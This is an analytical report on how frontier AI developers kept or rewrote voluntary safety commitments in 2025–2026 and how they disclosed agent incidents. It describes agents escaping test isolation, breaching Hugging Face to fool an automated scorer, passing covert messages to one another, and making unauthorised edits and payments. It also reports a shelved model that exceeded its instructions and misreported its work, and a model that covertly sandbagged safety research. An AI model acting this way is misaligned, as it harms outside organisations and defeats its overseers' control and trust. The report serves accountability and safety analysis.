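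Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas each expert knew best. They used absolute standards rather than ranking the companies against one another, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the results across areas. On its scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F 0.

| Developer | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Published framework | Framework grade | Overall grade |
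|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, as Google | Signed, as Google | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Yes | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Not signed | Signed, as Zhipu | No | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Not signed | No | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
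| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed | No | F | F (0.33) |

xAI's framework earned only a slightly better grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got with no published framework at all. The institute says that the ratings of the Chinese companies largely reflect the regulations they work under. The experts still thought that publishing a weak framework was worth very little.

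Meta's overall grade rose from the previous edition, in December 2025, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades. The experts also criticised leading developers for weakening their pause pledges. However, small changes in grade could have other causes, since the institute had added two indicators and a new panel member.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of AI, and its index reflects that. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. The institute also chose the experts, and at least one of them, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Readers can check many of the facts behind the grades in the published evidence, but they can't see how much the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades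 confidential.

More importantly, the grades measure how close companies come to what the experts think they should do, much of which goes beyond anything the companies signed. For example, no company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, but the White House commitments don't require such a plan. A company could therefore get a poor grade despite keeping every promise it made, or a respectable one despite breaking a promise, if it did well enough in other areas.

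The index doesn't solve the problem of secrecy either. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. It didn't grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. That avoids the doubtful zeros in Wang and colleagues' scores, but it means the index doesn't assess a promise that every White House signatory made.

### Did signatories do better?

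Unlike Wang and colleagues' study, the index includes companies that didn't sign, which allows a crude comparison. The four developers that signed the White House commitments have the four highest grades. They are also rich American companies that had worked on AI for years before signing, so they might have scored highest without signing.

The nine companies divide differently on the Seoul commitments, and here signing looks less useful. Mistral signed but scored lower than Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which didn't. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are more comparable because both are Chinese companies without a published framework. Z.ai signed and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't sign and scored 0.87. One pair of companies proves very little, especially as the index gives some credit for signing itself, but these scores are no evidence that signing changed much at Z.ai.

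A company can publish a framework without its staff following it. The index records that Anthropic and Meta had put most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks fully into operation, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. Its source for Anthropic is the company's own survey answer. Even if the index is accurate, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not finished putting their frameworks into practice more than a year after the Seoul deadline, and nobody outside the companies had verified the progress recorded for Anthropic and Meta.

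## What do developers do when a promise becomes costly?

The Seoul signatories could publish a safety framework without delaying any product. A system card is harder to produce on time because the company has to write it while rushing to launch. A pause could be a much greater sacrifice, since a developer that stops training may lose its lead. How developers act in those situations is better evidence of whether they keep their promises than the number of documents they publish.

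### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card, claiming that the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on every major new model, and had promised in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. The White House promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

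On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. But a few days earlier, TIME reported, Google had given access to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. It had only a brief section on safety tests and left dangerous capabilities for a later report. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that one AI governance expert called it "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results of specific tests, and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Model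 cards* dates the latest version of the card to 27 June, three months after the model's release.

At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the government-run UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It also told TIME that the institute received the model only after the March release. The institute's tests therefore couldn't have affected the decision to launch.

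It is debatable whether Google broke its promise, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text gives a number of days, and Google could argue that a late report still counts. But a safety report is most useful to people who are deciding whether to use a model, and by 28 April the public had been using this one for a month. Some people also think public launch is the wrong deadline, because a company's own staff use a model first and much of the danger may arise then. That would be a reason to report before launch, so it doesn't justify Google's delay.

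Google wasn't the only company with a late or missing report in 2025.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February | 22 days later | It had tested the tool rigorously |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | 22 days later, with detailed results after 34 | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April | None | It was not a frontier model |
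| Grok 4 | July | None by 29 August | None reported |

None of these companies announced that it was dropping a promise. Google argued that its promise didn't apply yet, and OpenAI argued that no report was due for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had the better case, because the White House promise covers only models beyond the frontier, and OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Still, a company that decides which models its promise covers can avoid the promise without breaking or changing it.

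If Google had really finished its tests before the launch, keeping the promise would have delayed the launch by about three weeks at most. A company that won't wait that long to write up good results seems unlikely to delay a launch for months because of bad ones.

OpenAI did better in November 2026, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. But by then, California's Senate Bill 53 required developers to publish a report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI's voluntary promise influenced what it did.

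### Pause pledges and competitor clauses

A pause pledge is more demanding because nobody knows how long the missing safeguards will take to build. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each published some version of this pledge between 2023 and early 2025, and all four have since changed it.

| Developer | Earlier pledge | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: no pause without a significant lead over competitors |
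| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" after safeguards | April 2025: may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
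| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model whose critical risks it cannot reduce | By June 2026: a weaker commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute |

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted the institute's campaigning. That matters less for this finding than for the institute's grades, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy. The finding is hardest to assess for Meta, because the institute gives little detail about the company.

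OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people once a competitor is selling it.

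Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. If one company secures its model's weights, for example, thieves can still steal an equally capable model from a competitor with weaker security.

Anthropic made the most consequential change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do.

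Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The developer that paused would also fall behind and could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this argument some support. In the model, a leader that slows down alone earns slightly less than one that races, and its rival keeps racing anyway.

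But their calculation concerns a firm's profits, whereas Anthropic was making a claim about everyone's safety. That claim holds only if Anthropic's rivals are less careful and unwilling to slow down in response to a pause, and if the pause would last long enough to change who is ahead. Any developer can persuade itself that it is the careful one, so all of them could use the same argument to keep going.

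The condition about a significant lead is a more serious problem. A rival can stop OpenAI from using its clause by behaving well, but Anthropic's condition depends on the rival's position rather than its conduct. Anthropic would not have to pause if a competitor were one month behind, however careful that competitor was. If every developer adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause at a time, and none would in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

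All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, whose pause pledge makes no exception for what rivals do. A company could therefore follow its rewritten framework fully and still depart from what it promised in Seoul. It could reply that the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach, but on that reading it is hard to see what the pause pledge still rules out.

The Future of Life Institute's experts want companies to treat the pause as a red line whatever their competitors do. They warn that conditional pledges encourage a race to the bottom, since one careless developer allows all the others to relax their safeguards. One expert said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. That seems to blame Anthropic too much, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both tied their safeguards to competitors' behavior about a year earlier.

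### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

A company breaks a promise when it acts against a text that still applies, and rewrites the promise when it changes the text first. Rewriting is more honest, and rivals learn about it immediately, but it can damage cooperation more in the short run.

Suppose a developer in the assurance game thinks its rival is 80% likely to comply, above the two-thirds it needs to keep complying itself. If the rival secretly skips a promised test, the developer doesn't know, so it keeps complying. If the rival instead announces that it will test only when convenient, the developer's estimate might fall to 40%, and the developer will stop testing too.

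Once a developer discovers that a rival has secretly broken a promise, it has reason to doubt everything else the rival has promised. A company that openly withdraws one promise may keep some credibility for the rest, and the promise that replaces it may even be more believable. If nobody thought Anthropic would give up its place in the race, its unconditional pledge did little to reassure rivals, and withdrawing it took away less reassurance than its wording suggests.

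Rewriting a pledge also does a company less harm than breaking it, because customers and regulators who would punish a broken promise may accept a revised policy, especially in a field where everyone expects policies to change. But if a company can rewrite a pledge to pause as soon as keeping it would hurt the business, rivals should assume from the start that the company will pause only when doing so doesn't hurt. A long notice period before any weakening took effect would make the pledge more useful, because rivals could rely on it for at least that period.

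Rewriting a framework doesn't always weaken it. In August 2026, OpenAI was revising its framework because its models were outgrowing it, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was also adding safeguards at the time.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

By the summer of 2026, all four companies had given themselves more freedom to continue their work. Yet in the following months OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of it, and OpenAI cancelled a release, although no law required them to.

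| Step | What came before it | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; an upcoming model, Astra, showed signs of critical hacking ability | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
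| OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had got around limits on its internet access | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did poorly on internal safety tests | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. Smaller training runs and evaluations had continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the pause was much narrower than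 a halt to development.

OpenAI had promised something close to this in its framework, which requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. It then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and it kept many tasks involving Astra on hold until they met stricter security rules. This is probably the clearest case so far of a developer accepting real disruption to its own work when a model approached a threshold in its framework.

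But the framework may not have been the main cause. OpenAI started restricting its models immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. A company whose models have just broken into another business has plenty of reasons to stop and fix the problem, even if it never promised to. Anthropic's pause supports this reading. The company gave up its unconditional pledge in February, but its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described pausing some of its work anyway.

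OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Both claims come from the company itself, but the safeguards it describes do sound expensive.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. It began after an agent in training, which OpenAI had meant to keep offline, reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, and they found ways to escape and reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it restarted training. OpenAI kept the models off the internet when training restarted, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber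 Incidents*.

Each pause dealt with a specific fault and ended when OpenAI decided that it had fixed enough. They resemble the biologists' moratorium of 1974 in that respect, though they were far shorter. A pause pledge has to work when a model is too dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safe, a harder case that neither pause tested.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a sacrifice, because the company had planned to release it in October. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In July Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's experts, had accused companies of planning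 to release systems even when that was demonstrably unsafe, but OpenAI held this model back.

Those faults would also have annoyed paying customers, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back, much as chemical companies had a financial reason to prevent accidents. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so the delay didn't leave the market to its rivals. A model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would better test whether a developer keeps a promise that costs it money.

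The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that Anthropic was due to list on the stock market days later and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This put a lot of pressure on OpenAI to release a model, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, explained that models now need a safety review before internal use and another before public release. OpenAI runs these reviews itself.

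Rivals didn't wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google released two new Gemini models at around the same time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still matched Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pauses, but it evidently remained competitive. The argument that a lone pause hands the lead to less careful rivals is therefore unconvincing for pauses of two or three weeks, though it may still be right about a pause of a year.

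### Support for a joint slowdown

If one developer pauses, its rivals can continue, so the obvious solution is for all of them to pause together. Within days of each other in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also said he would support a pause.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the companies would pause only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company promised to go first. The proposals also left open what would start or end a pause and who would decide.

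These conditions make sense in the prisoner's dilemma. If a pause takes effect only when each side can verify that the other has stopped, neither can take advantage of the other. With the payoffs used earlier, each side would get 3 if both paused and 1 if both continued, so both would prefer to pause.

But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a pause under conditions that nobody has met. A developer that wanted to race could make the same offer, confident that the United States and China wouldn't agree in time. Rivals therefore learn little from the offer. They would learn more if a company worked to meet the conditions, for example by paying for ways to let others check its training or by accepting limits before its rivals did.

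In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI said it would match that. Neither made a similar commitment to slow down. According to Zvi, Amodei later published a second part with five proposals for legislation and some further steps that Anthropic had taken alone.

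OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this measure of AI progress could help developers pace themselves. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. A base model is one that has not yet gone through later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. A common measure would help developers agree on what slowing down means, but this one would miss progress from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August. Someone outside the company would also have to confirm the figures.

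Any check would also have to be fast. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival relying on public statements would have believed OpenAI was still paused. OpenAI had no duty to tell anyone sooner, because it had paused on its own. In a joint pause, a delay like that would give rivals good reason to suspect cheating and restart their own training.

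## Who discovered the AI agent incidents of 2026, and how soon were they disclosed?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems their developers had not meant them to reach. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Most of the known incidents happened while developers were training or testing models, and some led to the pauses of August and September.

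The incidents bear on two norms, sharing information about risks and keeping models under control during testing. Developers promised the White House in 2023 that they would share such information, and members of the Frontier Model Forum promised one another the same in 2025. The clearest joint statement of the second norm is in the White House Accord, under which companies should ensure that their models don't hack systems or access them in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most of the incidents happened before the accord, so they didn't breach it, but they show how well some of the signatories controlled their models shortly before signing.

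The delay in the table runs from the start of each incident to the first public account of it.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer knew | When those affected heard | When the public heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic | By 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
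| OpenAI's agents edit a German wiki | From mid-May | Outside researchers; some OpenAI staff also knew | Weeks before the press report, according to staff | Unclear | Early September | Over three months |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 11 August | 10 September | By late September | About three months |
| OpenAI's model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | OpenAI | September | Unclear | Mid-October | Over three months |
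| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Found it themselves; heard of OpenAI's role on 20–21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Meta's models hack real systems in testing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear |
| Gemini incident that Google confirmed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Through a press report | Unclear |
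| OpenAI's agent reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI | The same day | Unclear | Late September | About a week |
| Gemini agents run by an outside firm probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI | Unclear | Found it themselves | By 16 November | Up to 27 days |

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the agents in its systems, stopped them and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI didn't yet know that the attackers were its own agents.

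On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems set off an investigation. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public a day later.

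One day from discovery to disclosure is fast, but OpenAI lost much more time before the discovery. In late May an internal team saw an agent use the internet when it wasn't allowed to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July agents disrupted an internal service so badly that it stopped working. OpenAI's security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the people leading that response didn't know that agents had been using the service to leave one another messages. An alert in June didn't stop the testing either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

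So some people at OpenAI had seen the problem about six weeks before the breach, but the people who could have acted on it hadn't understood how serious it was. This resembles the unintentional gaps between policy and practice that Crilly and colleagues found in companies with poor internal coordination. When OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July, it still described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment". Whoever wrote the announcement may not have known what happened in May.

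The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring, so OpenAI would probably have found the breach that week even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. It's less clear that the public would have found out so soon. By then Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet while helping it investigate.

Several outside groups then investigated what had happened. Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the agents had done. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. OpenAI let both groups talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

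METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the improvised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found, contrary to the usual account, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement had said that the models broke in to get the answers to a test, but according to METR and Redwood, the agents had already worked out how to produce those answers. A developer that believed OpenAI's first statement might respond by hiding its answer keys better, which would have done little to prevent this attack.

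But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warning in May, the alert in June, most of the response to the July outage, and the days when Hugging Face knew about the attack but OpenAI didn't know it was responsible. The outside investigators could explain what the agents did, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of why it took so long to notice.

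### What developers found in their own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It had found three incidents by the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the search covered more than 141,000 test runs.

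Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, and it urged other developers to search too. This is the best evidence that one company's admission can lead another to examine itself. It also reflects badly on Anthropic's earlier conduct. The earliest breach was in April, and nobody seems to have looked for three months, although Anthropic found it within about a day of starting to look.

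The victims could not be relied on to find the incidents without that search. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to The State of AI, while Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) reported that none of them had. Hugging Face and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noticed agents in their systems, but both have many staff who know AI well. An ordinary business or government office is less likely to detect an agent or work out whose it is.

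In *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, Muncaster (2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had later found a fourth case. Meta also came forward in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timing suggests that Meta was following the others, though it could have had its own reasons.

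Admissions seem to have spread from OpenAI to at least Anthropic, whereas bad behavior spread in Bicchieri and colleagues' charity game. After OpenAI disclosed a worse case, Anthropic could admit to three breaches without standing out.

OpenAI's search of its own records took longer and found more. One of its agents had gained access to non-public files in an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

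For the first 54 days of that delay, OpenAI didn't know about the incident, which was a failure of monitoring. For the next 30 days, it knew but hadn't told the Australian government. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what the agent had seen, but it had told Hugging Face about its role within about a day, when it understood much less. A preliminary warning is also enough for a portal's owner to start looking for weaknesses.

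Many of OpenAI's other cases surfaced just as slowly. By mid-October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four latest additions all dated from June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it.

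Detection improved after the summer. When an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, and OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitoring had not treated seriously enough. An incident on 6 October appeared on the disclosure page within ten days.

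Faster alerts help only with behavior that monitoring can detect. In early November, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research than on comparable tasks. OpenAI's own researchers noticed this, and the monitoring had mostly missed it, as Zvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

### What came out through journalists and outside testers

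From mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding. Outside researchers documented the edits, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. According to Fortune (2026), Reuters also quoted unnamed employees who had known about the incident for weeks and said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but it didn't say when it had learned of the edits.

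If the employees are right, this case is worse for OpenAI than the Medicare one, because the company had decided not to tell the public about the wiki at all. In the Medicare case, it was slow to tell a government but eventually did. Google likewise confirmed an incident involving Gemini after a press report, though outsiders can't tell from this sequence whether it had been planning to disclose the incident.

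Outside testers also found some failures, mostly in their own tests. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In October, agents run by a research firm, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's live website after the firm gave them an impossible task. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this independently, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Because Google didn't run the test, the incident offers some evidence about the model but little about how Google controls its own testing.

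An outside tester that sees only its own test runs would not have found the Medicare incident or Anthropic's breach in April, because the evidence of both was in the developers' private records.

### How the companies explained themselves

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation after the wiki report, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which meant telling the victim and the public quickly. It had considered the wiki edits misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards. It thought the wiki edits resembled examples it had already shared, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

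There was no agreed standard, and a developer can't announce every odd thing a model does in training. But the category mattered a great deal to outsiders, and OpenAI chose it. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked in a similar way. Whoever runs the wiki would presumably have wanted to know about the 15,000 unwanted edits, however OpenAI classified them.

In mid-September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and published six incidents under it. It had previously saved up several cases to publish together, but now promised to report sooner, even before it had fully fixed a problem. OpenAI had discovered some of the six incidents on 25 May, nearly four months before publishing them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

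Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved improperly on the websites of American government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said the government data they had accessed was public. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations but didn't name them all, because several had asked for confidentiality and it wanted each to decide whether to go public. Confidentiality is justified while a website still has a weakness to fix, but it also means the public may not learn of a developer's failure if the victim is embarrassed by it.

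Anthropic said its three models had wrongly believed they were still inside a simulation, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had written in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task. An outside partner had been involved in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

### The incidents nobody can count

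On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

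A month earlier, OpenAI's public page had listed 19 incidents. A count based on that page could therefore be far too low, even though OpenAI has published more than any other developer. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 61 cases, because the two counts may use different definitions and OpenAI kept searching in between.

The problem is worse for other developers, because a company that has reported no incidents may have excellent controls or may never have searched its records. On 20 July, Anthropic would have appeared to have had no incidents. So nobody can work out what share of incidents developers disclose, or fairly rank developers by how many they have admitted to. The delays in the table also understate the delay across all incidents, because they cover only incidents that eventually became public.

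Bonta argues in his complaint that the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been transparent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He may be right, but his most striking number comes from OpenAI, which searched its records and reported what it found. A rival deciding whether to search its own records could easily conclude that it is safer not to.

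## What ties a promise to practice when no outside auditor is present?

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but testing continued. When no outsider is checking, a safety promise depends heavily on employees like these, who may notice a problem but lack the power to stop the work.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied people whose job was to get technology companies to act on their published AI principles. They spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and interviewed 25 people. Most had worked on ethics or "responsible AI" at companies with at least 6,000 employees, though four worked in machine learning without such a role.

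The ethics staff interviewed met little open hostility, and engineers often wanted to help. But senior managers rarely gave ethics staff the authority to require anything, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time. One director, who wasn't on an ethics team, bristled when the interviewer asked if he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He said problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, though academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

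Launch dates caused much of the trouble. Executives set them to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money needed for an ethics review. Teams often asked for ethics advice only after training a model, when a serious objection could delay the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project early enough to change its design.

Companies also rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue or the number of users. One intern had to show that slowing users down to prevent harm was worthwhile. He needed proof that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, but he never saw anyone produce it. Engineers willing to check their models for fairness asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

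The same intern's team had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations did particular damage to ethics staff, whose influence depended on personal relationships that they then had to rebuild.

People who objected to a launch took a personal risk, because promotions depended on launches and targets. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work eventually left. He expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced the greatest risks.

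Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst stories may have been too afraid to talk. One of the co-authors worked at Google. The interviewees dealt mainly with problems such as unfair treatment of different groups. Nearly all developers published their safety frameworks after these interviews.

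A safety framework could remove some of these obstacles. It gives engineers a threshold in advance and can require tests early enough for the results to matter. A few interviewees worked at companies with a similar system, in which every project began with a compulsory assessment and a committee reviewed sensitive projects. They mostly liked it. But a framework still needs someone with the authority to enforce it when a manager is trying to meet a launch date.

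### Who can stop a launch?

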